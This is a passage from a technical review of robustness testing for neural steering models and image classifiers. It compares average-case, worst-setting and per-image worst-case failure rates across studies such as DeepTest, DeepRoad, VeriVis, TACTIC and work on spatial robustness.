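These are also counts, but the number of frames is available. The two Udacity recordings have 15,212 and 5,614 frames, and Zhang and colleagues describe transforming the whole dataset. Out of all 20,826 frames, Chauffeur's violation rate in snow is 23% at 10 degrees and 3% at 40 degrees, and Rwightman's is 1.6% at 10 degrees. The rain rates are less certain. Autumn's 5,279 violations are 25% of all frames, but if the rain tests used only the shorter recording, they are 94% of the frames tested, and every other rain rate is also almost four times as high.

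Autumn's row is constant, so every frame that changed its steering angle by more than 10 degrees changed it by more than 40. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn performs poorly because it has no memory of earlier frames. Another possibility is that the weather disrupts its first processing step, which computes how the picture moves from one frame to the next. If the generator draws slightly different rain in each frame, that step may detect movement unrelated to the road.

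The size of DeepRoad's bounds is also unclear. On the Udacity scale, which allows at most 25 degrees to each side, a change of more than 40 degrees would take the steering from nearly full left to nearly full right, and DeepRoad reports such changes in over 10,000 snowy frames. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, read the bounds as degrees of a steering wheel that turns 180 degrees each way. DeepRoad's 10-degree bound would then be 1.39 degrees at the front wheels. But the same paper divides steering wheel angles by 14.4 to convert its training labels, and that ratio would make the bound 0.69 degrees. DeepRoad's strictest bound could therefore be looser than the tolerances in DeepTest or much tighter.

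### Rules in plain English

Deng and colleagues let the tester write a rule as an English sentence, for example that the steering angle should stay the same if the lane lines disappear. A program parses the sentence, picks an image tool that can make the change, and checks the model's outputs on the original and altered pictures. Two of their rules concern steering, but most concern speed, for example that a car should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

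They trained three networks on A2D2, a public set of about 41,000 driving images: a version of Epoch, and two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet101, that they adapted to driving. The average steering errors were almost identical, between 2.65 and 2.73 degrees. With a tolerance of 1.39 degrees, the violation rates were not:

| Change to the picture | Image pairs | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
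| Lane lines removed | 476 | 0% | 16.0% | 0% |
| Buildings replaced with trees | 604 | 1.5% | 42.4% | 0% |

These rates have denominators, and they show that VGG16 relies on buildings to steer, which the average error doesn't reveal. The zeros are somewhat suspicious. Epoch had no violations when the lane lines were removed, even in a run with a tolerance of zero. Either the tolerance wasn't exactly zero, or removing the lane lines doesn't change Epoch's output at all, which would be strange for a steering model.

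The choice of denominator also affects the failure rate. Deng and colleagues started with 942 test images and discarded those in which the lane lines or buildings were too small to matter. The model would probably pass the discarded tests, so removing them tends to raise the failure rate, the opposite effect to DeepTest's filter. If the discarded images all counted as passes, VGG16's failure rate for the buildings would drop from 42% to 27%.

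Deng and colleagues also ran one relation, that rain should not change the angle, on the same 942 images with rain from three sources:

| Source of the rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn on the picture, as in DeepTest | 0.2% | 53.2% | 0% |
| Generated, as in DeepRoad | 1.2% | 57.4% | 0.1% |
| A newer image generator | 2.1% | 58.0% | 0.2% |

They conclude that better images reveal more failures, but the differences are small. For VGG16, the newest generator found 546 violations and DeepRoad's method found 541. The choice of model matters far more, with rates from almost zero to 58%. (The DeepTest row is a reconstruction with public code, because the original rain code wasn't available.)

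### A violation as a crash alarm

The 2025 digital-twin framework by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from DeepRoad's, uses violations to predict crashes. The test cases come from a simulator in which a steering model sometimes crashed the car. An image generator redraws each scene with snow, a narrower lane or a slightly different background, always at the same settings. The framework raises an alarm if the model's output, averaged over a short window, changes too much.

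The snow relation did best. It raised an alarm in 141 of 196 crash cases (72%) and in 72 of 480 normal cases (15%). DeepRoad, which Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison, caught 44 of the crashes (22%). They report that 66% of the snow relation's alarms were correct, compared with 15% of DeepRoad's.

That last comparison isn't fair, because DeepRoad was tested on 3,901 normal cases and the snow relation on only 480. The snow relation raised false alarms in 15% of normal cases, compared with 6.4% for DeepRoad. At 15%, it would have raised about 585 false alarms among 3,901 normal cases, and only 19% of its alarms would have been correct. It catches many more crashes than DeepRoad, but it also raises false alarms more than twice as often. It detected a violation in 32% of all cases, crash and normal together, and that figure would be lower in a sample with fewer crashes.

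### Which rate each test comes closest to

| Test | Compares the model's output with | Choice of settings | Closest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, simple transformations | Human angle | Up to ten per transformation, without those that the filter drops | Average-case rate, with equal weight on each remaining setting |
| Tian and colleagues, fog and rain | Human angle | No range of strengths given | Fixed-setting rate |
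| Tian and colleagues, search | Human angle | Whatever activates new neurons | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, DeepRoad | Model's own output | One generated version per kind of weather | Fixed-setting rate |
| Deng and colleagues | Model's own output | One version per rule | Fixed-setting rate |
| Zhang and colleagues, digital twin | Model's own output, averaged over time | One generator setting | Fixed-setting rate, on cases with many crashes |

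DeepRoad's training videos showed heavy snow and hard rain, so its fixed-setting rates are probably higher than an average over all snowy or rainy driving would be.

None of these tests reports a per-image worst-case rate, but the counts of Tian and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Chauffeur had 97 violations for brightness at λ = 5. If these come from the 1,000 seed images, with at most ten brightness levels per image, then between 10 and 97 images failed at one or more levels. That puts the per-image worst-case rate for brightness between 1.0% and 9.7%, not counting any levels that the filter dropped. Rerunning the released script could give an exact number, because each row contains the image, the setting and both angles.

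## How much does accuracy fall when the worst rotation and shift are chosen for each image?

The steering tests never report a per-image worst-case rate, but Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured one for image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017). They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about a tenth of its width and height. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after such a change, so the correct label stays the same. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier's accuracy was 92.6% on unchanged images, 60.9% with one random rotation and shift per image, and 2.8% with the worst rotation and shift for each image.

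### Four ways to pick the setting

A setting here consists of three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues picked it in four ways:

- Random: one setting per image, drawn at random from the allowed range.
- Worst-of-10: the most damaging of ten random settings per image.
- Gradient steps: a search that starts at a random setting and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is).
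- Grid: all combinations of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, which makes 775 settings. An image counts as correct only if the classifier is right at every one.

They ran these tests on three datasets. Besides CIFAR-10, they used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers had ordinary training, and the figures are the share of images they got right:

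| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| Random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The average-case failure rate is one minus the random accuracy, and the per-image worst-case rate over the 775 settings is one minus the grid accuracy. Both rates count an image as a failure if the classifier was wrong before any change.

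Average-case accuracy does not predict worst-case accuracy in these results. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers are about equally accurate under random rotations and shifts, but under the worst ones on the grid, the ImageNet classifier is right eleven times as often. The MNIST classifier is almost perfect under random rotations and shifts, but less accurate than the ImageNet classifier under the worst ones.

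Combining rotation and shift also causes many more failures than either alone. The MNIST classifier failed on 29.0% of the digits under the worst rotation on the grid, on 10.2% under the worst shift, and on 74.0% under the worst combination of the two. At most 39.2% of the digits failed under a rotation or a shift alone, so at least a third failed only when both were applied together. Testing one transformation at a time, as Tian and colleagues did in their simple steering tests, would miss failures like these.

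### Failures are concentrated on some images

The worst-of-10 result implies that some CIFAR-10 images are much more robust than others. If every image had the same 60.9% chance of being classified correctly under a random rotation and shift, only 0.7% (0.609 to the power 10) would be classified correctly on all ten independent draws, but 20.1% were.

| Dataset | Accuracy at one random setting | Expected worst-of-10 accuracy if all images were equally fragile | Measured worst-of-10 accuracy |
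|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% |

Some of this concentration is expected, because images that a classifier gets wrong before any rotation or shift will usually stay wrong. This effect is largest on ImageNet, where these images make up 24% of the total. If they always failed and all the others were equally fragile, the worst-of-10 accuracy would be 12.4% on ImageNet and 1.4% on CIFAR-10. The measured accuracies are far higher, so the images that the classifier initially gets right also differ a lot in how fragile they are.

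At least about 18% of the CIFAR-10 images must survive 70% or more of the settings. An image that survives less than 70% of settings has at most about a 2.8% chance of surviving ten draws, so such images alone could not produce a survival rate of 20.1%.

Only 2.8% of all images survived the full grid, so about 17 of every 20 images that survive ten random draws fail at some setting on the grid. Worst-of-10 produced 82% as many failures as the grid on CIFAR-10, 76% on ImageNet and only 36% on MNIST. Each MNIST image tends to fail at few settings, so ten draws usually miss the failures. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images fail at only a small number of settings, while about a tenth of the digits that the classifier originally got right fail at a fifth of the settings or more.

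A steering test could make the same comparison with little compute by trying ten random settings per image. The gap between the average-case and worst-of-10 failure rates would show whether the failures fall on a few images or on most of them.

### Why gradient steps miss the worst rotation

Following the gradient is the standard way to find small changes to individual pixels that damage accuracy, and it works very well for them, but it barely works for rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one randomly chosen rotation and shift. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.7% with the gradient search and 60.9% with the random choice. The steps were long enough, since each covered 1% of the allowed range and 200 of them could have crossed it twice.

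A gradient search can miss the worst rotation and shift because of the shape of the loss. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images as a function of angle and shift, and the plots show many separate peaks, most of them low. The search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if the classifier still gives the right answer at the top. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles at which a classifier fails are also scattered. It may fail at 7 degrees, succeed at 9 and fail again at 14 (invented numbers), so a tester can't find the edge of the safe range and assume that everything inside it is safe.

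A rotation with a shift has only three parameters. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that this is part of the problem, presumably because a search with so few directions to move in can't get around a low local maximum. Having only three parameters also makes the grid search feasible.

A weak search for the worst rotation and shift makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 89.9% when gradient steps chose the rotation and shift for each image, and 69.7% when a grid search chose them. A tester who used only the gradient search would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of 30%.

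Other searches do without gradients. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) uses an evolution strategy, which tries random settings near the worst one found so far. The search widens when it finds a worse setting, narrows when it doesn't, and returns to its original width if it becomes too narrow. It still explores mostly one neighborhood at a time. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a program that covers the whole range. It divides the range into boxes, tests the center of each, and keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain the worst setting. It can also estimate how fast the classifier's output changes between tested settings, and from this it estimates how much worse the true worst case could be.

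The choice among these methods makes little difference when there are few parameters to search. An ImageNet classifier that was right on 74% of unaltered images fell to 58% with rotations of up to 20 degrees, whether the search used GeoRobust, a grid or a large number of random draws. With shifts and scaling added, accuracy fell to 46% with GeoRobust and the grid, and to 49% with random draws.

### Could black corners or a coarse grid explain the results?

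Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves empty corners, which the program fills with black. The classifier might fail only because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border around every image so that nothing left the frame, and trained new classifiers on the bordered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 70.2% at random settings and 6.6% at the worst setting on the grid, a little better than before. On ImageNet, it was 46.6% and 15.4%, much worse than before. Because accuracy on the grid was still low on both datasets, missing content does not explain the failures.

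The choice of filling does affect accuracy. In a smaller experiment, the empty areas were filled with a mirror image of the picture instead of black, and classifiers trained with one kind of filling lost a lot of accuracy when tested with the other. Some of the measured fragility may therefore come from artificial corners that no camera produces. Steering tests that rotate recorded road images also have to fill these corners.

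The grid might also be too coarse to find the worst setting. Yang and colleagues compared it with a grid of 10 × 10 shifts and 75 angles, or 7,500 settings in all. The finer grid lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 classifiers by 1.3 to 2.5 points, for example from 70.4% to 68.3%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the drop was less than one point.

They ran this check only on classifiers trained to resist rotations and shifts, and ordinary ones may have more failures hidden between the grid points. This hardly matters for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose accuracy of 2.8% can't fall much further. The ImageNet figure is less certain. ImageNet images are 299 pixels wide and can shift by up to 24 pixels each way, so the five shifts on the grid are 12 pixels apart, compared with 1.5 pixels on CIFAR-10. A shift of a single pixel can flip a classifier's answer, so the true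 worst-case accuracy on ImageNet is probably below 31.4%.

The number of settings a test needs depends on the transformation. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's internal description of an image spreads out as JPEG compression varies. Five evenly spaced compression levels captured nearly the full spread, while random sampling needed about 20. Compression has one parameter, and stronger compression usually does more damage, so such a small number of settings is unlikely to be enough for rotations.

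### Training on random or on worst rotations

One remedy is to train the classifier on rotated and shifted images, and Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first gives every training image a random rotation and shift from the same range as in the test. The second tries ten random combinations of rotation and shift for each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

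| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random settings | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier with random training was as accurate on average on randomly rotated images as on unaltered ones, but the grid search still found a failure for 41% of the images. On ImageNet, random training raised accuracy at random settings by 5 points and grid accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training did better on every measure, including average accuracy, because it concentrates on settings that still cause errors, whereas a single random setting is often one that the classifier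 already handles.

The advantage of searching for bad settings is smaller than this table suggests. Yang and colleagues added a training penalty that grows when the classifier's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original, which amounts to training on the metamorphic relation itself. With the penalty, training on one random setting per image gave a grid accuracy of 73.5% on CIFAR-10. Without it, random training gave 58.3% and worst-of-10 training gave 71.2%. Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training gave 77.5%. Their best result, 78.9%, came from training on settings found by gradient steps, although such steps are a poor way to test the finished classifier.

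Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defense that needs no retraining, in which the model classifies several randomly altered copies of the picture and returns the most common answer. This alone raised grid accuracy on ImageNet from 31.4% to 40.2%, and accuracy reached 56% when voting was combined with worst-of-10 training. On MNIST, voting with an ordinary classifier lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

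Resistance to one kind of worst case does not bring resistance to another. Engstrom and colleagues tested classifiers trained on adversarial changes that can alter every pixel by a small amount. Their grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.0%, hardly better than with ordinary training. On MNIST it was 1.2%, compared with 26.0% with ordinary training.

### Newer vision models

Larger models trained on far more data than the old classifiers in these experiments have the same problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues used GeoRobust to test 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. All 18 lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy. The most robust was a large version of BEiT, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), which fell from 85.6% to 65.6%. Another transformer, Swin, fell from 80.2% to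 34.6%. They conclude that models with more parameters tend to be more robust, but there are exceptions. A transformer with 300 million parameters fell to 49.2%, while a ResNet50 with 26 million fell to 54.0%.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested models trained on very large image collections, including open-CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. They cut a window out of a slightly larger picture and moved the window by a few pixels, so real content enters the frame on one side and leaves it on the other. No black corners appear, and the result resembles what a camera sees when it turns slightly. They compared the label for the moved window with the label for the original one, which gives exactly an average-case and a per-image worst-case rate:

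| Model | Label changes at a random shift of size 1 | At the worst shift of size 1 | At a random shift of size 9 | At the worst shift of size 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |

Sizes are in pixels. DINOv2 is about twice as stable as the older ResNet50, but the ratio between its worst-case and average-case rates is nearly the same. At 9 pixels, the worst-case rate is 3.6 to 3.8 times the average-case rate for DINOv2, ResNet50 and open-CLIP. Open-CLIP is also newer than ResNet50 and was trained on a very large collection, but it fails slightly more often in every column.

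Changing the network's design can nearly close the gap for cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. Many networks shrink the image by keeping only some of the points, so moving the picture by one pixel can change which details survive. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, built a transformer that filters out fine detail before each such step. The ordinary version was right on 82.0% of unaltered images and on 70.9% at the worst of 169 cyclic shifts of up to 6 pixels. The new version was right on 81.8% and 81.3%, but took seven times as long to train. Real cameras don't produce cyclic shifts. With shifts that move content out of view, the new network was still the most robust of those they compared, but its accuracy fell.

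Rotation has no equally neat solution yet. In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write that pretrained vision models still often misclassify rotated, scaled or sheared images. Their method leaves the classifier unchanged and first tries to undo the transformation by searching for the version of the image that seems most like the training data.

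### What does not carry over to steering

We cannot infer the corresponding figure for a steering model from an accuracy of 2.8% on CIFAR-10, because a steering model's failure rate depends on the tolerance, whereas a classifier's answer either changes or stays the same.

The closest experiment with a continuous output comes from aviation. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that works out an aircraft's position from a camera picture of the runway. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. An error of more than 1,000 meters counted as a failure. On 100 images with rotations of up to 30 degrees, gradient steps again did no better than random draws, while GeoRobust found more failures at every range of angles. The weakness of gradient search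 is thus not peculiar to classifiers. (If the network found no runway at all, Theau and Ducoffe set the error to 5,000 meters, so some of the failures are missing answers. A steering model always returns an angle.)

In the runway test, rotating the image does not change the correct answer, because an aircraft that rolls to one side is still in the same place. Yang and colleagues prove a theorem that relies on this condition. Suppose the probability that the correct label is "dog", for example, is the same for every allowed version of a picture. Then, with unlimited data, the classifier that does best on the worst version of each image also does best on unaltered images, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. The SVHN result is consistent with this, since house numbers keep their meaning when tilted and worst-of-10 training raised accuracy from 18.9% to 90.4% on the grid and from 95.5% to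 96.0% on unaltered images.

Road images don't meet this condition, because a sideways shift can change the correct steering angle. If an image is rotated because the camera has slipped in its mount, the car should steer as before. But rotation also moves the lower end of the road to one side of the picture, as drifting out of the lane would, and it may not be possible to tell from the image alone which happened.

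A search for the shift that changes the steering angle most will tend to find the largest shift, where the correct angle has also changed most, and will count a sensible correction as the model's worst failure. Worst-of-10 training with the original angle as the target would then teach the model to ignore signs that it is off course. Bojarski and colleagues instead changed the target along with the image. For a classifier, the allowed range can extend to 30 degrees because tilting a photo of a dog doesn't change its label. For a steering model, the tester needs either a range so small that the correct angle hardly changes or a rule for how the angle should change with each rotation and shift.

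## What does a worst-case search find in steering models?

The grid of 775 rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tried on each photograph could miss a failure between two grid points. Kexin Pei and colleagues avoided this problem with VeriVis, a program that tests every distinct picture a transformation can produce within a given range. Pei and coauthor Suman Jana also worked on DeepTest. The team ran VeriVis on four steering models. One is Rambo, which produced most of DeepTest's fog violations. The others, Dave-orig, Dave-norminit and Dave-dropout, are open-source versions of NVIDIA's 2016 design.

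### Why a range of angles gives a finite number of pictures

A program that rotates a picture rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest whole number, so many neighboring angles give exactly the same picture.

If a pixel is 50 places to the right of the center, rotating the picture by c degrees moves it up or down by 50 × sin c places. Rounded to the nearest whole place, this shift is 0 below 0.57 degrees, 1 between 0.57 and 1.72 degrees, and 2 from there to 2 degrees. So the pixel jumps exactly twice between 0 and 2 degrees.

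VeriVis makes this calculation for every pixel and sorts all the angles at which any pixel moves. No pixel moves between two neighboring angles on the list, so every angle in that range gives the same picture and one test covers them all.

An image with n pixels has at most about n² distinct rotations, because each pixel can land in at most n places, and the actual counts are much smaller. Between −2 and 2 degrees, there are at most 8,370 distinct rotations for the 100 × 100 images that the Dave models use, and 106,722 for Rambo's 192 × 256 images. For 299 × 299 images, Pei and colleagues give 95,496 in their introduction but 225,552 in their table, which lists 95,496 under 224 × 224. The table is probably right, because the counts grow roughly with the cube of the image width, and 8,370 rotations at a width of 100 imply about 224,000 at 299.

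Changes in light are simpler. A brightness change adds a whole number to every pixel, so a range from −100 to 100 gives 200 altered pictures. A contrast change multiplies every pixel by a number that need not be whole, but the rounded pixel values change only at certain multipliers, so 32,512 multipliers cover the range from 0.5 to 2.

If a model passes all these tests, no setting in the range breaks the relation for that image. This holds only for that range and that way of altering the image. For example, a program that blends neighboring pixels when it rotates an image can produce many more distinct images.

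The time needed to check an image depends on the transformation. On a laptop with a graphics card, checking one image with Rambo took 1.6 seconds for brightness and 242 seconds for rotation. Checking all 5,614 Udacity test images would take about two and a half hours for brightness and 16 days for rotation. Pei and colleagues used ten random images per transformation.

### Violations in four steering models

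A test counted as a violation if the model's output differed by more than 0.1 from its output on the unaltered image. On the Udacity scale, 0.1 is 2.5 degrees. But that scale ends at 25 degrees, and the published examples include outputs of 38 and 44 degrees, so the conversion must be different for at least some models. If those models output radians, the tolerance is 5.7 degrees.

Pei and colleagues report the average number of violations per image. Dividing it by the number of distinct pictures gives an average-case rate in which every distinct picture counts equally:

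| Transformation | Range | Distinct pictures per image | Rambo | Dave-orig | Dave-norminit | Dave-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 45% | 18% | 40% | 28% |
| Contrast | 0.5 to 2 times | 32,512 | 37% | 35% | 57% | 18% |
| Blur (averaging) | 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 40% | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| Dilation (spreads bright areas) | 2 to 5 pixels | 4 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 48% |
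| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 106,722 for Rambo, 8,370 for Dave | 7% | 14% | 21% | 4% |
| Shift | Up to 10 pixels | 400 | 6% | 27% | 11% | 31% |

Some of these rates are high because the ranges are wide. Adding 100 to every pixel value turns much of a sunny road scene white. The rotation ranges are far narrower than the 30 degrees in DeepTest, but the failure rate still depends heavily on them. In a separate run with Dave-orig, extending the rotations from 2 to 3 degrees each way raised the violations per image from 1,361 to 3,573. The number of distinct rotations grew by about half, so the share that failed rose from about 16% to about 28%.

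Pei and colleagues don't report the per-image worst-case rate for steering, but their averages set a lower limit on it. Rambo averaged 89.7 brightness violations per image, or 897 across ten images. No image can have more than 200, so at least five of the ten failed at some brightness. By the same reasoning, dilation broke the relation on at least nine of ten images for Dave-norminit. For Dave-dropout under rotation, the average-case rate is 4%, but the per-image worst-case rate could be anything from 10% (all the violations on one image) to 100%. VeriVis tested every setting on each image, so its full results would give the exact rates.

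Two overall figures from the paper are easy to misread. The first is that VeriVis could verify on average 31.7% of the test images as safe. That figure comes from MobileNet, an image classifier, on 100,000 ImageNet pictures, and it averages four transformations with only three or four settings each. MobileNet kept the same label at every setting for 28.5% to 34.6% of the pictures. Its per-image worst-case rate was therefore between 65% and 72%, even with so few settings. (One of the four is mirroring, which Pei and colleagues left out for steering because it is unrealistic there.)

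The second is that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient search. This comparison covers only brightness and counts each failing setting as a violation. An image that fails at 65 brightness levels adds 65 violations to VeriVis's count, but a gradient search needs to find only one of them to show that the image is unsafe. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how many unsafe images the gradient search missed.

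Pei and colleagues also looked at where failures lie within a transformation's range. When they blurred a picture, MobileNet failed at every blur above a certain size. The failing brightness levels had no such threshold and were scattered, like the failing angles in the rotation tests of Engstrom and colleagues.

### One bad condition for a whole drive

VeriVis can pick a different brightness for every image. On a real road, the weather hardly changes between frames a twentieth of a second apart, so the worst-setting rate, which applies the same condition to all images, is closer to what a car would face in bad weather. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, searched for such conditions with a tool named TACTIC.

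TACTIC uses an image generator that separates a picture into its content, such as the shape of the road, and its style, such as the light, the clouds and the amount of rain. The style is a list of numbers. Combining one style with the content of every test image gives a whole drive in the same weather, so a style is a setting in the sense used in the second section's table.

The search starts from a random style, changes it slightly, applies the new style to all 5,614 Udacity test images and keeps the new style if it scores higher. It stops after 100 attempts without improvement. The score increases with the average change in steering angle and with neuron activity that earlier tests have not triggered, weighted equally. Li and colleagues use this search to collect four conditions for each type of weather or light, each taking about 15 hours.

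They also tested four random styles per type and a random search that uses the same score but draws new styles at random instead of improving the current one. They ran every experiment ten times for each method. The table gives the violation rates for Dave-orig at a tolerance of 10 degrees, calculated from their counts. It also includes DeepRoad, which produces a single fixed version of each weather condition.

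| Weather or light | Random conditions | DeepRoad's one version | Random search | TACTIC's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 11.7% |
| Rain | 6.6% | 8.7% | 16.2% | 43.6% |
| Night | 13.2% | 10.9% | 70.5% | 83.2% |
| Snow by day | 16.1% | 22.3% | 43.3% | 59.9% |
| Snow at night | 32.6% | 56.8% | 86.1% | 93.0% |

The first column of rates estimates the average-case rate within each type of weather, if the generator's random styles represent real weather. The last column underestimates the worst-setting rate, because it averages over the four conditions found instead of taking the worst, and because half of the score is unrelated to steering. Even so, the searched rate in rain is almost seven times the random one. The per-image worst-case rate is at least as high as the worst-setting rate, so for snow at night it is also at least 93%.

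DeepRoad's failure rates are mostly much closer to those under random conditions than to those under conditions found by search. This suggests that testing one fixed version of a type of weather gives little information about the worst weather of that type.

A looser tolerance widens the gap. At 20 degrees, the violation rate at night is 1.2% for random conditions and 61% for the searched ones. At 40 degrees, random conditions at night produced about 2 violations in 22,456 tests, and the searched ones produced about 4,300. Random testing would make the model look safe from large errors at night. (These bounds have the same doubtful unit as DeepRoad's.)

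The sunshine row is a control, because the Udacity recordings are already sunny. Redrawing them with a random sunny style still causes violations in 5.8% of the images. The random rate in rain is only slightly higher, so some of the violations there may come from the redrawing and not from the rain.

The search is also noisy. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, the violation rate under TACTIC's rain conditions was 54% instead of 44%.

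The score does not include how often such conditions occur, so the search may settle on light or rain that almost no driver meets. Li and colleagues asked 34 people to compare generated pictures with real ones, and in 44% of the pairs for TACTIC the participants could not tell which was real. This is evidence that the individual pictures are realistic, but a realistic picture can still show a very rare condition.

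### Searching through combinations of changes

The gap between random and guided search also appears with simple changes to color and light. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for the combination of three or five changes that does the most damage when applied to every image, so they too estimated a worst-setting rate. They chose from a list of 211 changes, such as a brightness change of a given strength, so there are about 400 billion possible combinations of five.

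Their random search draws combinations and keeps the worst one. Their evolutionary search keeps a population of ten combinations, favors the more damaging ones, swaps parts between them and changes some entries at random. None of their models steers a car, but one labels every pixel in street scenes filmed from a car. The figures are accuracies:

| Model | Unaltered | Worst found by random search | Worst found by evolutionary search |
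|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (three changes) | 99.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-10 (five changes) | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Street scenes (five changes) | 86.2% | 45.8% | 31.1% |
| Face detector (five changes) | 87.8% | 51.6% | 17.4% |

The comparison is uneven in some rows. For the photographs and the street scenes, the evolutionary search ran three times and tried about three times as many combinations as the random search. The best evidence for evolutionary search comes from the face detector, where it did far more damage with about 6,000 combinations than random search did with 15,000.

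For the digits, Volpi and Murino plotted the model's accuracy under 10,000 random combinations. The model handled a large share of them well and rarely failed severely. The evolutionary search took about 310 trials to find a combination that lowered accuracy as much as the worst 0.1% of random ones, while random draws would need about 1,000 on average.

### Fog that a network learns to draw

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained an image generator to add fog that makes a steering model turn. The generator learned the look of fog from real photographs taken in and around Zurich. The researchers also rewarded it for moving the steering angle on the foggy picture away from the angle on the clear one, aiming for a change of at least 0.5 radians, or about 30 degrees at the steering wheel.

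One network draws all the fog, but it takes each picture as input and can adapt the fog to it. The failure rate could therefore be higher than the rate for uniform fog at its worst setting, and a separate search for each picture could raise it further.

On a model called AutoPilot, the steering angle in this fog differed by 1.09 radians (62 degrees) on average from the angle in ordinary generated fog. On a second model, from the company Comma AI, the difference was 0.76 radians (44 degrees). These figures show a large gap between the two kinds of fog, but they don't give the average-case rate because they don't measure how far ordinary fog moves the angle from its value on a clear day.

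A generator with this goal may also succeed by hiding the road. Machiraju and Balasubramanian point out that a blank picture would change the steering angle too, so they balance changing the angle against keeping the picture recognizable. When they asked ten people to judge the fog, about 48% found it real enough. A large steering error is not evidence of a weak model if a human driver couldn't find the road in the picture either.

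Training on the generated fog reduced the average change in AutoPilot's steering angle from 1.81 to 0.17 radians on fog of the same kind. A new generator trained against the improved model might find other weaknesses, as a second search often does after adversarial training.

### What newer tools measure

Recent tools make such comparisons easier to run. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) introduced PerturbationDrive, a library that alters camera images and compares the model's output with either the correct value or its output on the original image. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) describes a version in which testers set the type, strength and random seed of each change, so others can repeat the test exactly. This version also offers a search-based mode for driving in a simulator, and rain or smoke that stays consistent from one frame to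 the next.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies each perturbation to a test dataset at every strength level and feeds the images to DAVE-2, NVIDIA's 2016 design. It reports the mean squared error and the largest change in steering angle from the unaltered images. The largest change is a worst case over images rather than a failure rate, because a single frame determines it. Adding images can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The same runs could also be used to calculate average-case, worst-setting and per-image worst-case failure rates for any tolerance, because they cover every strength level.

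Conditions can also change during a drive. The search in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) can change the weather, the light and the other road users in a simulator at every time step. This makes the number of possible tests enormous, and the worst sequence of conditions can be worse than any constant condition.

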